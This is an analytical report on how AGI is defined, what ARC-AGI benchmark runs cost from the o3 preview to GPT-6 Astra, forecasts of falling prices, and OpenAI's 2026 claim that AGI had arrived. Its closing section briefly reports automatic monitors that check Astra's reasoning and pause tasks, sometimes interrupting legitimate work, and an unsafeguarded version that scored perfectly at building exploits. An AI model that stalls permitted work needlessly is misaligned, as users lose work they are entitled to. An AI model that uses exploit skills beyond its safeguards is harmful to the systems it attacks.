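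Superhuman adaptable intelligence is more like AGI than its name suggests. A system that could learn anything important would meet Goertzel and Pennachin's description of AGI, which requires that a system can solve new problems but not that it reaches a human level. It would also need to retain what it learns between sessions, which GPT-5 couldn't do, or it would have to specialise again in each new one. Unless "important" is defined, testers can't tell whether a system has succeeded, and they face the same endless list of tasks that Goldfeder and colleagues object to in other definitions.

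Speed of learning is still useful to measure, and neither of the ten-part schemes gives it much weight. A company that changes its payroll software wants to know how soon its AI system will be reliable again, and at what price. Neither speed alone nor Chollet's measure includes the price.

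## December 2024 to November 2026: What the most general systems cost to run

ARC Prize, the foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the ARC tests, publishes the cost of each run beside the score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that intelligence involves both solving problems and using few resources to do so. The results are therefore a rare public record of what it costs to run AI systems on unfamiliar problems, although all the problems are puzzles or games.

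### From coloured grids to games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 is the current name for the coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. The test-taker has two attempts at each answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes the puzzles harder, for instance by requiring the solver to apply several rules in sequence. People spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

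The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier.

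The score depends on how many moves a system makes compared with a fairly good human player on a first attempt. If the person needed 10 moves and the system takes 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. A system that finished every level but used 41% more moves than the person would score about 50%, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the system finished half of the games.

A model can generate a million tokens between moves without lowering its score, so the cost of running it needs a separate column.

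ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished it, so the 100% is a collective result and an average person would score lower. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

### The o3 preview, December 2024

For years, language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in 2024, scored 5%. Then OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, an early reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 private puzzles at two settings. For each puzzle, o3 produced six samples, or separate attempts at reasoning, in the low setting and 1,024 in the high setting.

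| | o3 preview, low | o3 preview, high | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | 87.5% | 97% and 98% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million | – |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes | About 30 seconds |
| Cost per puzzle | About $27 | $4,560 | About $5 |

OpenAI hadn't published a price for the preview, so the costs here use the price of a later model, o3-pro, at $80 per million tokens. At that price, the high setting cost $453,000 more than the low one and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per extra puzzle. ARC Prize guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning much as AlphaZero searches through moves. If so, it faced the fast-growing search that Newell and Simon had described.

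The $5 for a person is much more than the wage for solving a puzzle. At $25 an hour, someone who solves one in 30 seconds earns about 21 cents, so most of the $5 presumably paid people to turn up. Compared with wages alone, o3 was even less economical than the table suggests. OpenAI had also prepared o3 by training it on 75% of the public training puzzles.

### Under 1%, March 2026

By the time ARC-AGI-3 came out, reasoning models were doing well on the older puzzles, but they could hardly play its games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10%.

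All four used what ARC Prize calls the standard setup. ARC Prize tells every model, in the same short prompt, that it is playing a game and should win. ARC Prize supplies no tools, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a typical person, because a full test could otherwise cost tens of thousands of dollars.

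The next models did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why. On the standard setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. They often noticed what a key did without working out its purpose. In one game, Opus saw that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined them to copy the target picture. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves with a wrong idea of what clicking did, but never worked out the right idea, which the second level required.

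A team at Duke University wrote software that let a model run code to search its record of past moves. With this software, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The team had seen only three of the public games while building the software. As with XCON's rules, they had put knowledge of a particular kind of task into it, and the result depended on whether the next task was similar.

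### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to clear nearly all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports each score on both the standard setup and a new one, the Provider Adapter, which uses the model developer's features for managing long tasks. For Astra, the adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

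There are 55 games in the set that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. Dividing the cost of each run by 55 gives the cost per game:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $905 a game | 96.7%, $426 a game |
| Low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $874 | 98.4%, $351 |
| High | 54.8%, $740 | **99.9%, $342** |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $678 | 98.4%, $330 |
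| Maximum | **62.7%, $475** | 98.6%, $315 |

The two bold results, the best for each setup, cost $26,098 and $18,817 in total.

Astra usually cost less to run when it reasoned more, whereas o3 cost more. Each move requires another request to the model, so Astra probably saved money by working out the rules early and making fewer wasted moves. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

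Astra was still far more expensive than a person. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. A finished game cost $17.78, about a nineteenth of Astra's $342, though the gap narrows somewhat because the fee also has to cover the games people failed. ARC Prize also estimated that the electricity a brain would use costs 0.067 cents a game. That figure is fair for a biological comparison, but it leaves out most of what an employer has to pay for a person's work.

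Astra learned these games more efficiently than most people by Chollet's definition, which counts the experience a learner needs but not the computing it uses. It was still far from what Goertzel and Pennachin call efficient intelligence, which takes computing into account.

### Which setup to believe

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9%, which people then compared with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the scores came from different tests, because Sol had used the standard setup. On that setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The article also pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard setup with maximum effort.

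OpenAI had complained about this before Astra. After Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, OpenAI said Sol could beat that score with the latest version of its interface and two additional settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, and ruled out software made for the benchmark. Letting developers use different settings could make comparisons unfair, but Chollet thought it was acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

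The standard setup is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass with it. But customers normally use the developer's own system and have no reason to discard its reasoning between moves, so the adapter's score and price are more relevant to them. On the games that Astra solved with both setups, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast, so an estimate based on the standard setup would have overstated the bill.

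The setup can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, but the 100% came from the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The results list gives no costs, so the September runs are the better guide to the price of a game.

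### What happens to the price of an ability

The cost of reaching a given score falls very quickly once some model has reached it, but reaching a new score is expensive.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting for 67 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The o3 preview had cost $4,560 a puzzle for about the same score, nearly 7,000 times as much. But on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%, the best score at the time, in a run that cost about $10,000, or $180 a game.

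| Ability | Early cost | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| About 88% on ARC-AGI-1 | $4,560 a puzzle (o3 preview, 1,024 samples, December 2024) | $0.67 (Opus 4.8, low setting, 2026) |
| More than half of ARC-AGI-2 | $31 a puzzle (Gemini 3 Pro with added software, late 2025) | $1.68 (Opus 4.8, low setting, 2026) |
| Nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 | $342 a game (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's adapter, September 2026) | – |

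The added software in the second row, made by the company Poetiq, had the model revise its answers repeatedly. Chollet and colleagues report that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from 81 cents to $31, about 38 times as much. A later model passed 54% for a small fraction of that cost.

Some of the fall in price probably came from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data now includes, deliberately or not, many puzzles like those in its first two tests. Its evidence includes a transcript in which Gemini 3 used the usual ARC numbering for colours, although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor any reference to ARC. A model trained on many similar puzzles can solve a new one with less reasoning, which lowers the price of solving ARC puzzles more than that of solving unfamiliar problems.

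Even the newest models differ in price for the same ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored equally on its general index at their maximum settings. Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable $7.63, mostly because Astra generated about a third as many tokens. One of ARC's games cost about a hundred times as much as one of these tasks.

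### How soon a game could cost as little as a person

The research group Epoch AI has the best-known estimate of how fast prices fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter on average, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year. In January 2025, reaching one score on a test of doctoral-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

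Astra cost $342 a game, about 19 times the $17.78 that ARC Prize paid a person for a finished game. If Astra's cost fell 13-fold each year, it would reach $17.78 in log 19 / log 13 = 1.15 years, or about 14 months, in November 2027.

The date depends on what the person earns. ARC Prize's fee comes to $77 an hour before bonuses, more than most office work pays. At $25 an hour, the eight minutes of a typical successful attempt would cost $3.38. Astra's price would take 22 months to fall to that level.

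The date depends much more on the rate. Roodman and Bye found slower falls for game-based puzzles, between 7-fold and 10-fold a year. The full version of their study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), also measures scores on benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead built a price index from some 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for the quality of the models, and found a much slower fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 2-fold.

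| Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach $17.78 a game | Time to reach $3.38 a game |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (average of five benchmarks) | 14 months | 22 months |
| 7-fold (slowest rate for game puzzles) | 18 months | 28 months |
| About 2-fold (Zhu's index) | 4 years | More than 6 years |

The results differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the market. A company that switches models every few months will do better than Zhu's figure, but one that has built its work around a carefully tested model may do worse.

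Zhu also found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used so many more tokens that they cancelled out the drop in price per token. On that measure, the gap would never close. Astra is some evidence against that conclusion, since it used fewer tokens than its main rival. Zhu's result also describes what people bought, including better models, rather than the cheapest way to do one fixed task.

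Prices may fall faster at first. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score initially falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors match its system's ability. If Astra's price kept falling at the initial rate, it would reach $17.78 in about eight months.

Older estimates vary too widely to settle the matter. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies that found yearly price declines from about 3-fold, on a set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold. Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two other doubts. Nils Lehr noted that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the fall. Another reader expected the price of finished work to drop much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, because finished work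 also needs retries, checks and somebody to approve the result. The second doubt matters more for civil use. Software can check whether a level in one of ARC's games has been completed, but somebody has to read a contract to judge whether it is any good.

### The price of an open problem

Some problems are so hard that a wage is a poor comparison. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from those Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

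A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none with the same budget.

The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each solution. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought Astra's total to five solved problems and the total cost to over $220,000, or $44,000 per problem. The 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and less than $5,400 together. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, because nobody knew beforehand which problems Astra could solve.

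Astra was too expensive for a game that an ordinary person can finish in eight minutes, but $44,000 per success was arguably a bargain for the unsolved problems Bloom had picked. Solving any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal, and many had resisted mathematicians for decades. Paying a mathematician for even one year of work on such a problem could easily cost more, with no guarantee of a result.

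The Lean requirement probably raised the cost. In one example from Epoch AI, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result that the proof relied on. Progress was quick, and by 29 October Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month.

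Cost figures as complete as these are unusual. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that announcements of AI results often omit the number of attempts and the computing used. If the failures were left out here, a reader would see only the $218 and the $247.

### Chips and electricity

The price of a run doesn't show how much the developer spent to make it possible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Customers will eventually have to cover this spending if the companies are to make a profit, which lends some support to Lehr's doubt.

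Cheaper answers haven't reduced the total amount of computing either, because people use so much more of it. In November, the International Energy Agency projected that under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). Facilities for AI account for about three quarters of the increase.

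The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth. These constraints would probably keep the newest abilities expensive for longer than the price trend implies. A system that uses $342 of computing on one game competes for the same chips as one that answers a science question for a fraction of a cent.

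## September to December 2026: The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Neither of them defined AGI, so we can check the claim only against existing definitions, including OpenAI's own.

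### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

Brockman's claims about AGI varied in strength. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about now, "and I think it might be about this model". He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the model that crosses most people's threshold could be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

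A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and it was not. According to The New Stack, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), the answer was that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Huang was blunter. His whole post was three words long, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Nvidia's interest in selling chips does not make Huang's claim wrong. But TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted it as his second such declaration of the year, and the two are hard to reconcile because AGI can arrive only once. Gary Marcus, who had disputed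 the same claim about the chatbots of 2023, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed ambivalent about AGI. In July he told a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙). A few days before Astra came out, he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and something "like an irrelevant marketing term". The second quotation deserves some caution because it comes from *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that a bot appears to have written.

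虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, lists three answers about AGI from three OpenAI executives: that it will arrive by the end of the year, that it is 80% complete, and that it is a spiritual concept. The article argues that this disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would still be arguing if it had. That conclusion doesn't follow, because two people can agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI if they mean different things by the word.

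### The Charter and the Microsoft contract

Since 2018, OpenAI's Charter has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes this definition, which is stricter than Brockman's. "Outperform" means that equalling people isn't enough, and "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs somebody to check every step. "Most" leaves room for failures. The Charter does not require one system to do all the work, so a large enough collection of narrow programs might qualify.

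For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its biggest investor, also depended on the term AGI. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before that point. Declaring AGI would therefore have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems that could earn about $100 billion in profits.

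That test measures income and has very little to do with intelligence. A fully general system would fail it if OpenAI gave the system away, while a narrow one that was very good at placing advertisements might pass. Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, and this test is a strong example.

In October 2025 the companies changed the terms so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models made after AGI, so a declaration would no longer have ended those rights. It could have reduced Microsoft's income, however, because OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed that AGI existed.

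According to 虎嗅网, a fixed term has since replaced the AGI trigger, and Stratechery's interviewer also said the definition was finally out of the agreement. Brockman could therefore say "AGI era" in September without starting a dispute over billions of dollars. The change also removed the reason to convene the panel, which might have been the only body with the authority and motive to settle on a definition.

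### Does Astra meet OpenAI's own definition?

AGI Society gathered the scores that OpenAI reported for Astra. They are very uneven:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating ordinary computer software) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through typed commands) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 57.2% |
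| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

The scores show how many tasks Astra completed, but not how people would have done on them. A professional might score 95% on one of these tests and 20% on another. Without human scores to compare, nobody can say whether Astra outperforms people, which is the Charter's criterion.

虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but for about 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Few jobs tolerate a 20% failure rate, and an employer who accepted that rate for a day's work would still need someone to check on Astra about every hour.

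Even so, OpenAI's demonstrations were impressive. Axios describes Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. Astra can also draft a tax return from a wage statement. But a demonstration shows only that a system can do a task once, and a person is still expected to check the draft tax return.

Most of the occupations in Nilsson's employment test aren't mainly manual, so Astra's lack of a body doesn't settle whether it is AGI. But nobody has shown that Astra does those jobs better than people. On the public evidence, the claim that it met the Charter's definition was unproven in September, and the reliability figures make it look false.

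### The tests Astra has and hasn't taken

AGI Society also assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, but for some of them it used evidence from other models. Its entries for the Turing test and the Lovelace test both cite earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain through its design.

Borrowing the Turing result is probably harmless, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both won most of their games and it would be surprising if Astra were worse at casual conversation. The Lovelace test, however, made sense for programs in which people wrote every rule. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network arrives at a given sentence, so on a loose reading of the test, such a network passes by writing a limerick.

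Other abilities have not been tested directly. AGI Society's survey of past proposals includes Wozniak's coffee test, Goertzel's robot student, robots that work in unfamiliar surroundings, self-driving cars and a machine that runs its own laboratory experiments. None of the Astra results in the review involves a robot. This hardly matters for a definition limited to cognitive tasks, but Newell and Simon's phrase "any real situation" would include physical situations, such as working in a kitchen.

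Astra most clearly passed ARC-AGI-3, with a nearly perfect score in OpenAI's preferred setup. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI systems, but Astra's result proved it wrong. Its staff called the result meaningful progress but declined to call Astra an AGI. When they launched the test, they had warned that a full score would not prove a system was an AGI.

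Their caution is justified because every game has fixed rules, the same move always has the same effect, and there is a definite way to win. A customer complaint has none of these features. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of AGI and that there may never be a single test for the whole.

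Live Science reports a harsher complaint from independent researchers, who say Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. This may be fair for some benchmarks, but it poorly explains Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, where the standard setup gives every model the same short prompt and Astra still scored about twice as high as any earlier model.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a bet. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had agreed on ten tasks and wagered on whether AI would manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In short form, the AI has to:

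1. follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything
2. do much the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies and obituaries without making things up
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a plain description
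7. write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
8. write screenplays that could win an Oscar, on the same terms
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms
10. turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AGI Society reports that the two men regarded eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. His remarks are quoted in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*.

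That looks too severe for at least two of them. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are simple, but Astra learned nearly all of them without instructions, which is most of what task 4 requires. For task 10, Astra converted a long new proof about the flow of fluids into checkable form within days of its launch. AI has clearly made a start on both tasks but finished neither, because "almost any game" and "any proof" are much broader than this.

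Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something more like superintelligence. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, and tasks 7, 8 and 9 require prize-winning work. Even if it did the other seven perfectly, it would still have to write a Pulitzer-standard book or do something equally rare. Hardly any person could pass, so the threshold is too high for testing whether AI has matched an ordinary educated adult. Marcus already had a better one in the ten-ability definition of AGI, which he helped to write with Hendrycks and colleagues.

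Simpler tasks are more informative. An AI that makes up court cases when doing legal work, or makes up children for the subject of a biography, fails at something a careful junior employee can do. It would be useful to know how often Astra makes these mistakes.

### Creativity, learning and efficiency

Ben Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. His first objection is strange, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do at a computer would easily meet most definitions of AGI. He presumably means that it helps with the work he gives it but doesn't come up with the ideas.

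ARC Prize's records contain modest counterevidence. While playing, Astra invented its own shorthand to track each game. One note recorded the turn and the player's position, direction and items in a single line. When it could run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, another for combat once the guards turned out to matter, and a third to predict their patrols. Nobody had told it to do any of this. This is the kind of inventiveness a good engineer shows, though Goertzel may well want more than that.

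Musser also raises the objection that current models can't learn on the job. Brockman answers in the Stratechery interview that it makes no difference whether a memory sits in the model's weights or in a scratchpad, as long as the system adapts to what its user needs. He said people had assumed two years earlier that models would need to take in enormously long texts, but plain written notes had turned out to go "unreasonably far".

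Brockman had another piece of evidence, which partly supports the claim of AGI and partly counts against it. Over the year, OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions to teach their models the company's way of doing things. Some of these instructions now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself. Goertzel's test for narrow AI is how much a person must rework a system when the task changes, and by that test this is a real gain in generality. Digital's engineers could not discard XCON's rules in this way. However, Astra acquired this ability from a new and very expensive training run, not from working at OpenAI for a year. The shorthand from the games has the same limitation. 虎嗅网 points out that Astra discards it afterwards and can't build on it in the next task.

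Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, objects that current AI systems are wasteful. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing for the simplest question. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better.

This sets the bar above human level, so it can't be a requirement for matching people. The milder complaint about computing is sound, because Astra cost about 19 times as much as a person for each finished ARC game. Customers will care about that cost regardless, but whether it counts against Astra's intelligence depends on the definition. Goertzel and Pennachin would say it counts only against Astra's efficient intelligence.

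Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks the argument ended years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. He sees no such separation in language models, and calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to everything else. This explains how the models came to do so many things, but much less about how well they do each one, which was the problem with his claim in 2023. That problem has shrunk a great deal since then, and anyone who accepted his definition at the time has no reason to be surprised by Astra.

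### Mathematics by a different model

In the same week as Huang's post, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. AGI Society points out that an internal OpenAI model, stronger than Astra, found the proof. Astra formalised and verified it.

The proof is better evidence than Astra's shorthand against the view that AI in general lacks creativity. But it is little help in judging whether Astra is an AGI, because Astra didn't find it. AGI Society similarly notes that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems have done collectively.

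The proof also does not show that the stronger model is general. Mathematics counts for only ten of the hundred points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. It also suits machines, because a computer can check a formal proof just as it can check who won a board game. Solving such a famous problem would be astonishing for anybody, but it would not show whether the model could run a payroll.

Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. He may have been referring to everything the company has, in which case the best evidence may be in models that outsiders can't test. The Charter's definition allows the achievements of several systems to be added together, since it uses the word "systems". Under a definition based on what one machine can do, someone first has to give that machine all the tasks.

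### The definitions against the evidence

| Definition | What it requires | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Open-ended tasks from a description or a few examples | Yes, and so did earlier models |
| ARC Prize | Any human skill, acquired as efficiently as people acquire it | In simple games, yes; elsewhere unknown |
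| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning | Possibly; nobody has published a full comparison |
| OpenAI's Charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not shown, and reliability counts against it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten human abilities | No published score; lasting memory is the likeliest gap |
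| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks, some at prize-winning standard | No |
| Newell and Simon | Human scope in any real situation | Not shown, especially for physical action |

Huang is right by the definitions in the first two rows, and wrong or premature by the others. The definition of Competent AGI is the most worth following, because it is close to what most people meant by AGI before 2023 and because a determined tester could establish whether a system meets it. The test would need a broad set of tasks, skilled people to do the same tasks, and a rule for how many tasks count as "most".

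### How forecasts move with the definition

Forecasts of AGI depend on the definition just as much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, collected the main ones as they stood early in the year:

| Who is forecasting | What they are forecasting | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI companies | AGI, by their own definitions | Within one to four years |
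| Prediction markets, and models based on computing trends | AGI, by various definitions | The 2030s |
| AI researchers, in a 2023 survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The last two rows are 69 years apart, although they come from the same survey. Most of the gap seems to come from asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since jobs are made of tasks. Sarma and colleagues instead explain the gap by saying that full automation requires companies to deploy the machines as well as invent them. But Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, told people to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore adoption.

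The review found that a change of wording can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. The estimates also change sharply between surveys. A year earlier, researchers had put the two dates at 2060 and 2164, which were 13 and 48 years later than the 2023 estimates. The 2023 answers also predate reasoning models and Astra.

Better definitions wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. Forecasters usually improve by finding out where they went wrong, but here they mostly can't, because events have settled hardly any of the field's forecasts, and Astra's launch settled none of those in the table.

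## The end of 2026: How near general systems are to civil use

Customers can use GPT-6 Astra without deciding whether it is AGI. How near such a system is to civil use depends on who can get it, how often it finishes a whole job correctly, how many people and organisations rely on it, whether it can do physical work, and what the law allows. By December 2026, general systems had progressed much more in some of these areas than in others.

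### Access

Astra reached the public in stages. Organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access got it first, according to Axios, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. A week after the launch, OpenAI was offering it in ChatGPT Work, its programming tool Codex, and to outside software developers. Astra stayed off in large companies' accounts until an administrator turned it on.

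The public version of Astra does less than the one OpenAI tested. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI delayed the launch to add safety tests and limited the strongest abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A company can ask the public version to review its code and fix weaknesses, but Astra will refuse to write an exploit that proves a weakness is real. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, came from a version without these safeguards, so ordinary customers can't get that performance.

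The safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work too. Automatic monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions. They may pause a task in ChatGPT until the user reviews it, or stop the task if a developer's own program is running Astra. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

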